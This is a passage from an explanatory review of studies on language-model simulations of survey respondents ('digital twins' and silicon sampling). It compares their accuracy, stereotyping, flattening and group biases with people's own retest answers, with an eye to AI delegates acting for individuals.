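The personality questionnaire gives each person a score from 1 to 5 on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Park and colleagues correlated each person's five scores with the simulation's five. The average correlation was 0.73 for simulations built from demographics, 0.83 for those built from interviews and 0.86 for those built from the combined input. When people retook the questionnaire, their two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.95.

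Much of the 0.73 comes from a trait profile that many people share. Demographic simulations missed each trait score by 0.65 points on average, the same error as giving everyone the sample's average score. The average error was 0.57 for interview simulations and 0.47 for combined simulations, while participants' retest scores differed from their earlier scores by 0.30. The correlation across people, computed trait by trait, was only 0.56 for interview simulations, compared with 0.86 for the retest. The interviews helped, but the simulations still ranked people on a trait much less accurately than participants' own repeated answers did.

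### Games with real money

The five games included the dictator game, in which a player decides how much of $5 to share with a stranger. In the trust game, one player sends money, which is tripled, and the other decides how much to return. In another game, players contribute to a common pot. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither does than if both do.

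None of the prompted simulations predicted these choices clearly better than the sample average did. On a scale from 0 (a perfect prediction) to 1 (the largest possible error), the average error was 0.27 for simulations given demographics, 0.28 for those given interviews and 0.29 for those given the combined input. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and using participants' own retest choices gave 0.21. Within each game, the interview simulations' predictions correlated at 0.11 with participants' choices, compared with 0.44 for the participants' own retest.

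Without any information about the person, the model sent half of its money in the trust game, put half into the common pot and always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. Real participants sent 68%, contributed 74% and cooperated 64% of the time. Adding the interview and survey answers brought cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma closer to the real rate, from 98% with demographics alone to 70%. In the other two games, the simulations still gave about half.

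Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show how people see themselves and which values they express, but not how they act on those values when money or reputation is at stake. For example, a person who praises generosity in an interview may still keep $5 rather than share it.

This is plausible, but the experiment cannot distinguish it from more mundane explanations. When the researchers had a model look for evidence in 200 transcripts, it found that no one had said how they would play, and it found a basis for guessing in only 5.5% of cases. The games are also noisy, since people made the same choice again only about half the time. An interview that asked how someone treats strangers, or a record of what they have done, might predict their choices better. The researchers propose collecting both hypothetical allocation choices and observed behaviour.

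An agent that spends or bargains on the woman's behalf would need to predict her conduct, and there is no sign here that an interview is enough for that. A proxy for her considered judgment would need to represent what she thinks is right on reflection. She may believe she ought to give more than she does. In that case, a simulation that matched her choices in the dictator game would misrepresent her view.

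### Distortions in the simulated sample

A set of simulations can predict individuals fairly well and still misrepresent the population as a whole. Park and colleagues measured eight such distortions, comparing demographic prompts with the combined input.

| Distortion | Demographics | Interview and survey | Real people | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answers are off (Glass's Δ, ignoring sign) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 50% |
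| Answers vary too little (ratio of standard deviations) | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 | 57% |
| Distance between answer distributions (in answer steps) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 49% |
| Answers to different questions correlate too strongly | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 60% |
| Share of variation along a single dimension | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 64% |
| Correlation of attitudes with ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 60% |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 | 46% |
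| Excess of self-interested choices in the games | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 | −4% |

The median improvement was 53.5%, but none of the eight distortions disappeared. The fine-tuned model's median improvement was 69%, though it had trained on other participants' answers to the same questions and experiments. Richer input also narrowed some accuracy gaps between demographic groups.

The fourth, fifth and sixth rows concern how a person's opinions fit together, which matters a lot for moral questions. Real people hold mixed views, so the woman might go to Mass, support assisted dying and oppose the death penalty, and knowing one of these things gives only weak evidence about the others. When a prompt says that someone is conservative, the model tends to fill in the rest of a conservative's opinions. With demographic prompts, the simulated attitudes followed ideology about twice as closely as real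 ones do. The interview and survey answers removed more than half of this excess, but a sample of these simulations would still make people's moral views look more neatly grouped by ideology than they are.

The simulated answers are too regular partly because of the task itself. Any method that picks the single most likely answer for each person tends to leave out the unlikely answers that real people sometimes give. The decision trees that Park and colleagues trained on survey answers also varied too little, with a ratio of 0.85, and their answers to different questions correlated 1.45 times as strongly as people's. The language model seems to add further distortion, since these correlations were 1.74 times as strong as people's for the combined simulations and 2.83 times as strong for the demographic ones.

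In one of the five experiments, participants read about a nursing-home employee who had switched patients' medications, either on purpose or by accident, and then chose one of five tasks, some of which involved assigning blame. People who read the deliberate version were more likely to choose the blame tasks. The effect was 0.41 standard deviations among participants, 0.81 in the combined simulations and 2.52 in the demographic ones. The simulations got the direction right but greatly overstated how much intent mattered. Across the five studies, interview simulations exaggerated effects by a median factor of 3.3 with GPT-4o and 5.2 with Claude Opus 5.5, the more accurate model.

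The last row of the table measures "hyper-rationality", the tendency of simulations to make the best-paying choice more often than people do. Park and colleagues worked out that choice in each game and counted only errors toward it. The name fits awkwardly, because the simulations sent less than people did in the trust game, where sending everything paid best. When the researchers counted errors in both directions, the combined input closed 42% of the gap, nearly all of it in the prisoner's dilemma.

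Researchers don't need simulations to learn what the population thinks about a question that a public survey has already asked. The published 2022 General Social Survey came closer to the participants' overall distribution of answers than any of the prompted simulations did. The interviews were useful for predicting individuals' answers, because simulations built from them were much more accurate at this than the survey's most common answers.

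### The person or the generic answer

Demographic simulations agreed with a generic simulation more than with the people they stood for, as the twins did in the earlier mega-study by Peng and colleagues. Among 200 participants, a demographic simulation matched the generic one 75% of the time and its person 61% of the time, but the combined simulation matched the generic one 64% of the time and its person 73% of the time. Participants repeated their own answers 80% of the time.

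A simulation that departed from the generic answer at random would be worse than one that always gave it. When the combined simulations did depart, they matched the person's actual answer in 67% of cases, compared with 49% for demographic simulations.

A harder version of the test replaces the generic simulation with one that is given the person's age, gender, race, ideology and party. A simulation that agrees more with this demographic prediction than with the person is stereotyping. Simulations built from short self-written paragraphs did badly, with 75% agreement with the demographic prediction and 60% with the person. Interview simulations still leaned slightly towards the stereotype, 72% to 69%. Only simulations built from the combined input agreed more with the person, 73% to 69%, which is a thin margin for a simulation meant to represent one particular woman rather than moderate white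 women of 58 in general.

### Where the extra accuracy comes from

Park and colleagues identify two ways a model uses an interview. In direct retrieval, the model finds the answer in the transcript, even though the interviewer asked about something else. Someone who is asked about their health and replies that they are too disabled to work has also answered a survey question about employment. In inference, the model combines what the person said with general knowledge. For example, it could reasonably guess one participant's view of the death penalty because she called herself very liberal on almost everything.

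To estimate how often each is possible, they had Claude Opus 5.5 read 200 transcripts and label every survey answer as stated, implied or neither. Besides the one answer in ten that the transcripts still gave away, they implied about three in ten more. The proportions varied widely by subject:

| Kind of question | Stated | Stated or implied |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and behaviour | 32% | 70% |
| Self-descriptions | 16% | 72% |
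| Political attitudes and votes | 2% | 26% |
| Social and moral attitudes | 1% | 24% |

The same model made the predictions and the labels, so its judgments of what a transcript implies are not independent of its predictions. Still, by these labels, about three quarters of a person's answers to social and moral questions (last row) were neither in the transcript nor reasonably clear from it, even after two hours of conversation. Correspondingly, the interview simulations were strongest on facts and self-descriptions, while the simulations with survey histories did better on attitudes, presumably because a person's other attitude answers are closer to what the model has to predict.

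The two mechanisms do not fully explain why the interviews helped. On questions where a transcript neither stated nor implied the answer, interview simulations were still about five points more accurate than demographic ones. Separately, the researchers used 59 participants' transcripts to rank the survey questions by how often an interview contains the answer, then removed the highest-ranked questions. With 80 questions removed, interview simulations had a normalised accuracy of 79%, compared with 71% for demographic ones. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully understand why. A transcript may contain many hints that are too weak to imply an answer individually but together make the answer easier to predict.

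For moral questions, this means the model is mostly extrapolating from some information about the woman's life and outlook to the opinions that usually go with them. It can produce the right answer without any access to the reasons she would give for it, and it will tend to fail where her view is unusual for someone like her.

### How much interview is needed

The interview is the most expensive part of building a simulation. At list prices, each answer from an interview simulation cost about 0.3 cents, compared with about 12 cents per answer for the participants' second round. If a shorter interview worked nearly as well, simulations would be much cheaper to build.

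When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview's questions and answers, equivalent to about 96 minutes, survey accuracy fell from 69.4% to 67.1%, retaining about three quarters of the interviews' advantage over demographic information. The personality correlation fell from 0.83 to 0.80.

They also replaced each transcript with a bulleted summary that kept the facts but not the person's way of speaking. Accuracy with the summaries was 68.7%, which preserved 91% of the transcripts' lead. Most of the useful information seems to lie in what people said rather than how they said it, at least for a model choosing among fixed survey options.

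The deletion test favours short interviews more than it may appear to. Random deletion leaves answers from every part of the script, and some of the remaining follow-ups may be based on deleted answers. A real 24-minute interview would have to drop topics or hurry through them, and Park and colleagues did not run one.

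## Twins built from survey histories and tested on new questions

Park and colleagues tested their simulations on a long-established survey, and their most accurate version had access to the person's other answers to that survey. A delegate would often face harder cases, such as a proposal that nobody has asked the woman about and that her recorded answers barely address. The largest test of twins on unfamiliar questions, which uses a public dataset, had much less encouraging results.

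### The Twin-2K-500 dataset

For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran four online surveys in early 2025. Of the 2,509 Americans who completed the first, 2,058 completed all four, which took almost two and a half hours on average and earned each of them $37. The first three surveys contained 500 questions in total, more than half of them from personality tests. The rest covered demographics, cognitive ability, economic preferences, 16 published experiments on judgment and decision-making, and whether the person would buy each of 40 products at a given price. The fourth survey repeated the experiments and the product questions, 88 questions in all.

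The researchers held those 88 questions back, put each person's other answers into a prompt, and had a model predict the missing ones. The twins scored 71.7% on a measure that gives credit for near misses. People's own retest agreement was 81.7%, so the twins' normalised accuracy, the ratio of the two, was 88%. Random guessing scored 59.2%, a normalised accuracy of 72%, so the twins were slightly more than halfway from random guessing to retest agreement. Toubia and colleagues also tried over a dozen variations, using other models, prompt formats, summaries and some fine-tuning, and all of them scored between 67.9% and 71.9%.

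The first test of the twins did not compare them with simulations given only demographic facts, so it could not show how much the hundreds of personal answers contributed.

### Nineteen new studies

Several of the same researchers made that comparison in the mega-study by Peng and colleagues. The team of 23 designed 19 studies in their own areas of interest, preregistered 164 outcomes, and invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back. Of these participants, 1,784 took part in at least one study. They said, for example, whether they would share a particular article, apply for a particular job or accept an algorithm in hiring. Each person's twin, running on GPT-4.1, then answered the same versions of the questions.

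*Science Advances* published the study in 2026. The manuscript of April that year gives these averages:

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy (1 − MAD/range) | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

A model given no information about the individuals improved on random answers by nearly nine tenths as much as the twins did. Adding 500 of a person's answers reduced the average error from 1.60 points to 1.51 on a scale from 1 to 7. The difference between the twins and the demographic simulations was too small to distinguish from chance.

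The personal data did more for the correlations. The twins' answers correlated positively with people's on 157 of the 164 outcomes, and the average was clearly higher than for demographic simulations. It was still low, since a correlation of 0.2 accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. (The correlation for the empty prompt is above zero because participants saw different versions of some questions, and the model responded to those differences.)

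Peng and colleagues use an example to explain how the twins got better at ranking people without getting closer to their answers. In their example, two people with similar demographics rate how little control they feel they have, one at 2 out of 7 and the other at 4. Demographic simulations might predict 3 for both, while full twins might predict 3 and 5. Both methods miss each person by one point, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order. One of the 19 studies had a similar result, with the correlation rising from 0.11 to 0.56 while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

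The better ranking could be somewhat useful for finding out which citizens would be more receptive to a policy. It is less useful to a delegate, who has to say whether the woman is for or against the policy. Knowing that she is probably more in favour than her neighbour is not enough to determine that.

The twins' average answer also differed from the human average, by 0.35 standard deviations on a typical outcome. Peng and colleagues calculate that surveying ten people would give an estimate about as good.

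### Twins that resemble the model or the stereotype

Peng and colleagues sort the twins' errors into five types of distortion. Two, uneven accuracy between groups and ideological slant, relate to the evidence on groups and topics. The other three concern how far a twin represents an individual.

They call the first *insufficient individuation*. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a 1-to-7 scale, a full twin's answer was on average 1.05 points from that of a simulation given no information about the person, and 1.51 points from the real person's answer. In an extreme case from the original Twin-2K-500 test, the choice was between two lotteries, one riskier and with a larger prize. People were split, but all of the twins chose the safer lottery, even though they were built from hundreds of answers that differed from person to person.

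The full twins also showed *stereotyping*, as they were closer to the demographic simulations (0.79 points) than to the empty ones or the people. If the 58-year-old woman were much more suspicious of hiring algorithms than most moderate white women her age, and her earlier answers hinted at this, her twin would tend to give the group's answer with a small adjustment.

These distances somewhat overstate the problem. Two simulations that run on the same model share its tendencies and answer fairly consistently, while people's answers contain noise that no twin could match. Even a very good twin's answers might therefore be closer to another simulation's than to its person's. This makes it more impressive that Park and colleagues' combined simulations passed the equivalent tests, although they beat the demographic stereotype by only four points.

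*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) also measures how closely simulated answers follow a stereotype. The study built 14,000 simulated respondents, each from the attributes and personal values of one participant in the European Social Survey. It compared their answers to 15 attitude questions with the participants' own answers and with statistical estimates of what a typical person with each profile would say. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers had a correlation of 0.59 with the typical answers but only 0.28 with the participants' own. For GPT-5-mini, the correlations were 0.55 and 0.26.

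Some of that shortfall is unavoidable. The profiles explained only 19.2% of the variation in people's real answers, so even the typical answer correlates with the real one at √0.192, or 0.44. If a model's answers are connected to a person only through her profile, the correlations should multiply:

$$r(\text{model, person}) \approx r(\text{model, typical}) \times r(\text{typical, person}) = 0.59 \times 0.44 = 0.26$$

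The observed 0.28 is very close to this. The simulation seems to have predicted the person only about as well as a somewhat inaccurate guess at the typical answer would.

The models also relied far too heavily on the profile, which explained 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the simulated answers as in the real ones. Running the same prompt again did not restore the missing individual differences, because the variation between runs was only 12% of the human variation that the profile leaves unexplained. Suchecki and Florès compare the model to a judge who applies a few cues more consistently than real respondents do. When they removed the strongest cue, the model usually switched to the next strongest.

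Limited evidence about a person can also leave the twin near the middle of the population. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave models people's Facebook posts and had them answer a 60-item personality questionnaire as the people who wrote the posts. The resulting predictions were not consistently better than those made without any text, or than values drawn from the general population. For people with very high or very low scores on a trait, the predictions often stayed near the centre. Some of the models tested (GPT-4, Llama 3.1, Gemma and Mistral) are now old, and a newer one may extract more from the posts. Even so, the results are a reason to be cautious about average error, which can look acceptable when a simulation treats everyone as typical.

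### Hyper-rational answers

The third distortion Peng and colleagues identify is *hyper-rationality*. The twins' answers reflected more knowledge and fewer of the usual mistakes than those of the people they simulated. In a study about fees and surcharges, for example, their answers tended to reflect perfect knowledge that the people lacked. The persona prompt included each person's results on numeracy and reasoning tests, but the model still used its own knowledge.

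Two examples from the original dataset are closer to moral judgment. In one, participants judged a doctor's decision to operate more favourably when the operation succeeded than when it failed, even though the successful operation was riskier. The twins approved of the decision in both cases. In the other, a vaccine has a 5% chance of killing the person who takes it but protects against a flu that kills 10% of the people affected. About 45% of participants refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of their twins. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, repeated the test with other models and reported twins' refusal rates for five of them, ranging from 0.2% to 9.4%.

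Many people would decide on reflection that it is a mistake to blame a doctor for bad luck, so the twins' even-handed answer may be closer to those people's considered judgment than their own first answers were. The vaccine case is less clear. If the 10% risk applies only to people who catch the flu, refusing is sensible for anyone whose chance of catching it is below 50%, and some people might also have a settled objection to risking death by their own act. The twins gave nearly the same answer for everyone, whatever the person's reasons, so the personal data had little to do with any match between that answer and someone's reflective view.

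### Why the interview study looks so much better

Detailed information about a person raised exact agreement from 60.4% to 72.8% in Park and colleagues' study, but raised accuracy only from 0.746 to 0.748 in the mega-study. The two studies differ in many ways, and other results help narrow down which differences matter.

Part of the contrast comes from how the researchers scored the answers. The mega-study's accuracy measure gives even random answers a high score, so it barely separates a generic answer from a good one. The headline correlations are even less comparable, because one study computed them across people and the other across questions. Zhang and Ma computed both kinds for the same twins on the Twin-2K-500 tasks. Across people, most correlations were below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks they were within the range expected from random answers. Across questions, they were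 medium to large. The choice of correlation does not explain the whole difference, because Park and colleagues' interview simulations reached a correlation of 0.56 across people on personality traits, compared with the mega-study's 0.20.

The form of the personal data explains very little. In Park and colleagues' study, survey histories predicted survey answers as well as interviews did. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) also did well without interviews. They built twins of 500 members of the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running survey not designed for this purpose, and predicted their answers to 183 held-out questions from the same panel. Among 60 combinations of model and method, the best correlation across people was 0.59 and the best accuracy was 78.8%, on the same measures that Peng and colleagues used. Picking the best results slightly overstates performance,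 and some of the questions, such as those about employment and household equipment, may be easy to predict from other answers. Still, a correlation three times as high as the mega-study's shows that survey answers can carry a lot of information about an individual.

A weak base model isn't a good explanation either. Park and colleagues used GPT-4o, which is older than the GPT-4.1 that Peng and colleagues used, and their interviews still raised agreement by about nine points over demographics. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the Twin-2K-500 data. None beat plain GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned down, which reached a correlation of 0.232. Centaur, a model other researchers had trained on the results of psychology experiments, did worse. The six models in Zhang and Ma's comparison scored between 67.8% and 72.0% on the original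 held-out questions, about the same as the first twins. A better model might still help. With Claude Opus 5.5, which came out after the mega-study's manuscript, Park and colleagues got almost four points more than with GPT-4o on the same kind of interviews.

Leakage is a more serious possibility, and it takes two forms. The first is that the person's own data may contain the answer. Park and colleagues' interviews still revealed some answers after the screening. This must explain part of the interviews' advantage, but it cannot explain all of it, because they also helped on questions that the transcripts neither answered nor hinted at.

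The second is that the model's training data may have included descriptions of the study. Peng and colleagues found signs of this in their own data. People tend to stay with a preselected option, and the twins showed this default effect strongly in a classic published experiment but not in a new one designed to test the same thing. A model can reproduce the published result of an experiment it recognises, which is a good reason to distrust twins that replicate famous effects. This is a weaker objection to the interview study's individual predictions, because published results of the General Social Survey describe groups, and the model would already have had that knowledge when it was given only demographics. However, published findings about which opinions go together could have helped it use the richer data, and neither study can rule that out.

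The remaining explanation is that the mega-study's questions were far removed from what the twins' data covered. A person's scores on personality, reasoning and thrift may contain little about whether she would share a certain article. Peng and colleagues checked this with a conventional statistical model, trained separately for each outcome on other participants' answers. Given the same 500 answers about each person, and up to 650 people to learn from, the model's predictions had a correlation below 0.29 with the real answers. The twins, with no examples, did as well as the statistical model trained on about 180 people. So the language model was using the data reasonably well, and the data contained little more that would improve its predictions. In Park and colleagues' study, by contrast, decision trees trained on other survey answers did about as well as the best prompted simulations,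 because one attitude often predicts another.

Park and colleagues' results fit this account. Their interviews helped a lot in predicting personality but had little relevance to the money games, where the correlation across people was even lower than the mega-study's average.

Studies of which inputs to give the model support the same conclusion. When Zhang and Ma predicted personality questionnaires, the answers most relevant to those traits worked nearly as well as the full set, and demographics worked less well. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, 2026) used the 40 purchase questions. An automated search, using 20 people and half of the products, reduced each person's history to seven answers about restraint in spending and a taste for unusual brands, with rules for when each should count. On 30 other people and the remaining products, this raised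 accuracy from 57.3% to 62.3%, and from 55.8% to 62.6% when the same predictions were scored against people's repeated answers. Larger models that read the entire history were not consistently more accurate than the small one. The one-point gain that Ye and colleagues got from reorganising survey histories also came mainly from the part of the profile describing what the person values. The part describing how the person makes decisions did not reliably improve overall accuracy.

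These improvements are small compared with the remaining gap, since people in Deng and colleagues' sample repeated their own purchase answers 85% of the time. Relevant information is also not always enough. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) suspected that the Twin-2K-500 experiments had too little to do with the personal data, so they added a study of how partisans think the other side sees them, where party identity is directly relevant. Better models and fuller profiles improved some scores but did not reliably reduce the number of real people a researcher would need to survey. This standard is stricter than matching answers because the twins must predict who will differ from the average. Zhang and Ma found a related weakness in personality questionnaires. In their comparisons of human and twin networks, more than half of the items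 were linked to the underlying trait more strongly or more weakly in the twins' answers than in people's, so the same score may not mean the same thing for both.

The existing data therefore largely rule out the form of the input and the age of the model as explanations for the conflict, and show that the choice of correlation exaggerates it. They cannot fully separate the effect of a question's subject from the effect of its novelty, because the mega-study's questions were mostly new to the model and distant from each person's recorded answers, while the survey questions in Park and colleagues' study were familiar and close to the rest of the data. A clean comparison would ask the same people old and new questions on the same subjects, with equally relevant information available for both. For moral questions, a researcher could ask about assisted dying in the usual survey wording and again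 through a newly written case.

Until someone does, a twin's record on familiar moral questions is weak evidence about its answers to unfamiliar ones. If the woman's care home proposes a companion robot that pretends to remember its residents, her 500 answers about personality and shopping may be of little use in predicting whether she would object. Deng and colleagues' result comes from one shopping task and 30 people, but it suggests that a few well-chosen questions about honesty and care would improve her twin's prediction more than another hundred about her personality.

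## How accuracy differs between groups, countries and topics

Pollsters usually want to know the views of groups rather than of particular people. A health ministry, for example, may want to know what share of the public approves of assisted dying, and how that share differs between Catholics and atheists or between cities and villages. Simulations that misjudge individuals could still give the ministry accurate estimates if their errors cancelled out, but not if the errors were all in the same direction or mostly affected one group.

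### Matching a population's totals

Lisa Argyle and colleagues coined the term "silicon sampling" in 2023. They turned the demographic answers of respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters, into short backstories and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer as those respondents. The simulated totals were very close to the real ones. For example, the simulated respondents had an average probability of 39.1% of voting for Mitt Romney in 2012, and the real figure was 40.4% (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Tastes without distinction*). In the hardest of the original tests, the model saw 11 of a respondent's answers and predicted a twelfth. Even in that test, the researchers compared overall distributions of answers and did not check each prediction against the respondent's actual answer (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey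 Transfer*).

Shibani Santurkar and colleagues (2023) compared models' answers to 1,498 Pew Research Center questions with those of the American public, and found that models trained on human feedback came closest to wealthier, better educated and more liberal Americans. James Bisbee and colleagues (2024) repeated the election-survey exercise and reported that every simulated average fell within one standard deviation of the human average. This test is lenient because, if the public splits evenly on a yes-or-no question, the standard deviation is 0.5, and a simulated sample that unanimously says yes would pass. Bisbee and colleagues also found that the simulated answers varied too little and shifted with the wording of the prompt. The simulated data often led to different conclusions from the real data about how people's feelings toward political groups depended on their demographics.

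Newer models still have these problems. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026) used GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model released in March 2026, to simulate 2,012 Singaporean respondents to the World Values Survey. The survey asks people in many countries about religion, morality and politics. Each persona prompt contained 14 demographic facts. Over 27 questions, the simulated averages differed from the real ones by about 0.4 standard deviations, and a simulated respondent gave the same answer as the matching person about 40% of the time.

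Nineteen of the questions asked whether some kind of conduct is justifiable, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). For benefit fraud, theft and a man beating his wife, the simulated average was 1.00, meaning practically every simulated Singaporean chose "never". The real average for benefit fraud was 2.51, so some real respondents said it could be justified. The simulations were too permissive on divorce and homosexuality, averaging 6.0 and 5.1 against 4.1 and 3.4 for real respondents, but were close on euthanasia, at 4.3 against 4.1. Lam and colleagues also tried putting all the questions into one prompt instead of several, which halved the cost. The two methods erred in the same direction on 24 of the 27 questions, so the errors probably come more from the model than from the procedure.

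### The respondent coverage gap

A simulation can match a group's overall approval rates and still misrepresent its members. Suppose half the residents of a town approve of assisted dying, half approve of the death penalty, and all four combinations of views are equally common. A simulation in which half the respondents approve of both and half approve of neither would get both totals exactly right, but it would leave out the half of residents who approve of one practice but not the other.

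Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, devised a measure of this failure, the respondent coverage gap. They calculate it in five steps:

1. Treat each respondent, real or simulated, as a list of answers to the same 100 questions.
2. Measure the distance between two respondents by averaging, over the questions, how far apart their answers are.
3. For each real respondent, find the distance to the nearest simulated one.
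4. Take the 95th percentile of these distances. This picks out the people whom the simulation covers badly, without letting one very unusual respondent decide the result.
5. Divide by the same quantity among real people, which is the 95th percentile of the distance from each real respondent to the nearest other real respondent.

With H for the real respondents and G for the simulated ones,

$$\text{RCG}=\frac{d^{95}_{H\to G}}{d^{95}_{H\to H}}$$

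A value of 1 means that the simulated population matches real people as closely as another sample of real people would. Higher values mean that some real people have no close match in the simulated population.

Kumagae and Kaneko applied the measure to the American part of the World Values Survey and to the 2024 election survey. They defined groups, such as women in their thirties, by up to eight attributes and kept those with at least 100 real respondents. Each model then generated 100 simulated respondents per group. A simulated respondent answered the questions one at a time, and each prompt included up to three of its earlier answers. The six models ranged from small ones that anyone can download to cheaper versions of OpenAI's and Google's commercial models.

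The study compared the models with two methods that use no language model. One draws each answer independently from the real distribution, so a simulated person's view on abortion is unrelated to their view on religion. The other, a Gaussian copula, also reproduces the correlation between each pair of answers.

| Source of the simulated respondents | World Values Survey | Election survey |
|---|---|---|
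| Another sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Independent draws | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models, totals corrected afterwards | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |

Drawing each answer independently produces simulated people whose opinions are unrelated to one another, yet all six models did worse than this method in the main settings. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, since the researchers fitted both statistical methods to the same respondents they were trying to cover. To allow for this, the fourth row shows results after Kumagae and Kaneko adjusted the models' answers so that every total matched the real one. All six models then beat independent draws, but none beat the copula. So the models fail partly because their totals are wrong and partly because of how they combine answers within a person.

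Several other changes narrowed the gap. Showing the model all of a simulated respondent's earlier answers, instead of up to three, helped in all twelve combinations of model and survey, and in two of them the model then did clearly better than independent draws. Letting the smaller OpenAI model reason before answering also helped, and a little reasoning gave most of the gain. The larger GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better than independent draws on the election survey. Making the answers more random had little effect. Generating more respondents brought the models closer to real people, but slowly. Kumagae and Kaneko estimate that the three models they tested at the largest scale would need 500,000 or more simulated respondents to cover 100 real people as well as another 100 real people do. No setting they tried beat the copula with the same number of simulated respondents.

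Older measures can miss the problem. One of them scores how well a simulation reproduces the correlations between questions. Independent draws got 0.994, and one half of the real sample got 0.995 when compared with the other half. Kumagae and Kaneko prove that shuffling the answers to each question among the members of a group leaves this score unchanged, although the shuffling breaks up each person's combination of answers. A ministry that relied on such a score might convene a simulated citizens' panel that lacked people with unusual combinations of views.

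### Flattened and misportrayed groups

Kumagae and Kaneko also measured the distance from each simulated respondent to the nearest real one. For Gemma, Llama and the cheaper Gemini model, the ratio for these distances was below 1 on both surveys. Their simulated respondents clustered around typical people and did not represent the others. On the election survey, the other three models had ratios between 1.14 and 1.21, so some of their simulated respondents were unlike anyone in the real sample.

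These patterns resemble two failures that Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson described in 2025. Flattening makes members of an identity group seem more alike than they are. Misportrayal gives them the answers outsiders would attribute to the group, which may differ from what members say about themselves. For example, Catholics disagree about assisted dying, but a flattened simulation might show nearly all of them opposing it. A misportrayed one might give them the reasons a non-Catholic imagines they have.

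Flattening is a natural result of demographic prompts, because the prompt is the same for everyone who fits the description. Misportrayal probably has more to do with the model's training data, which includes text about a group by both its members and outsiders.

Musical taste is a good test of simulations because the real differences between groups are well known. Ma and colleagues used GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 to simulate 9,249 respondents to a 2012 American survey about the arts, and asked which of 17 kinds of music each one liked. Among real people with otherwise similar characteristics, women were about 11 percentage points more likely than men to like Broadway musicals. Among the simulated people, the difference was about 56 points, which exaggerates a familiar stereotype. Real women were also about 5 points more likely than men to like country music, which doesn't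 fit a stereotype, and the simulations removed nearly all of that difference.

### Whom the twins represent less well

As expected, richer data about a person reduces these group errors to a large extent. For each way of grouping their participants, Park and colleagues calculated the gap in points between the group whose survey answers the simulations predicted best and the group they predicted worst.

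| Participants grouped by | Demographics only | Interview and survey | Participants' own retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideology | 7.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Education | 6.9 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Income | 3.7 | 2.6 | 3.9 |

The last column is needed to interpret the others. Suppose liberals repeat 82% of their answers after two weeks and moderates repeat 77%. A simulation that captured both groups' settled leanings equally well would still match moderates less often, because moderates gave more answers that they would not give again. A five-point gap between the groups would then be little evidence that the simulation is worse at capturing moderates' views. If both groups repeated 80% of their answers, the same gap would be stronger evidence of that.

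Equal gaps do not prove equal treatment, however. Each ideology figure is the difference between the best and worst group, and the worst group may not be the same in both columns. Both gaps could be 5.2 points even if moderates were the least consistent with themselves and conservatives were the hardest to simulate. A matching retest gap also doesn't help people whose answers waver. A delegate that acts on one of those answers may be acting on something the person would take back, whether the error came from the simulation or from the person's own inconsistency.

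With the richest data, however, the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points. The gap by race ranged from 1.8 points with demographic facts to 3.6 points with interviews alone. Survey histories alone cut the ideological gap to 4.5 points, but interviews alone did not narrow it by a reliable amount. Gaps between men and women were below one point throughout. On personality and the money games, most gaps were no larger than those that appeared when the researchers assigned people to groups at random.

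In the mega-study by Peng and colleagues, twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. The analysis used 61 demographic indicators to predict how accurate each person's twin was, then varied them one characteristic at a time. It did not correct for how consistently each group answers. Part of the advantage for moderates may also come from twins staying too close to a generic answer, which reduces accuracy less for people whose own answers are near the middle.

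The music study found nearly the opposite pattern for status. Simulated tastes were further from real ones for people with higher incomes and more schooling, and slightly further for white respondents than for others. They were also further for women than for men, the only result that fitted the usual expectation that the less privileged group fares worse. Age, income, education, gender, race and urban residence together explained only 6% of the variation in accuracy. Simulations therefore do not always represent disadvantaged people worst. Which group is simulated least accurately seems to depend on the subject and on the kind of mistake the model makes.

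Twins can also misrepresent everyone in the same direction. Peng and colleagues found that their twins leaned "pro-human". Compared with the people they represented, the twins were more likely to say that people are fair and trustworthy, more willing to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare, and more favourable to regulating fees and surcharges. The twins also leaned "pro-technology". They were more accepting of hiring by algorithm and considered targeted advertising less intrusive. But they gave lower creativity ratings to ideas they believed had come from humans.

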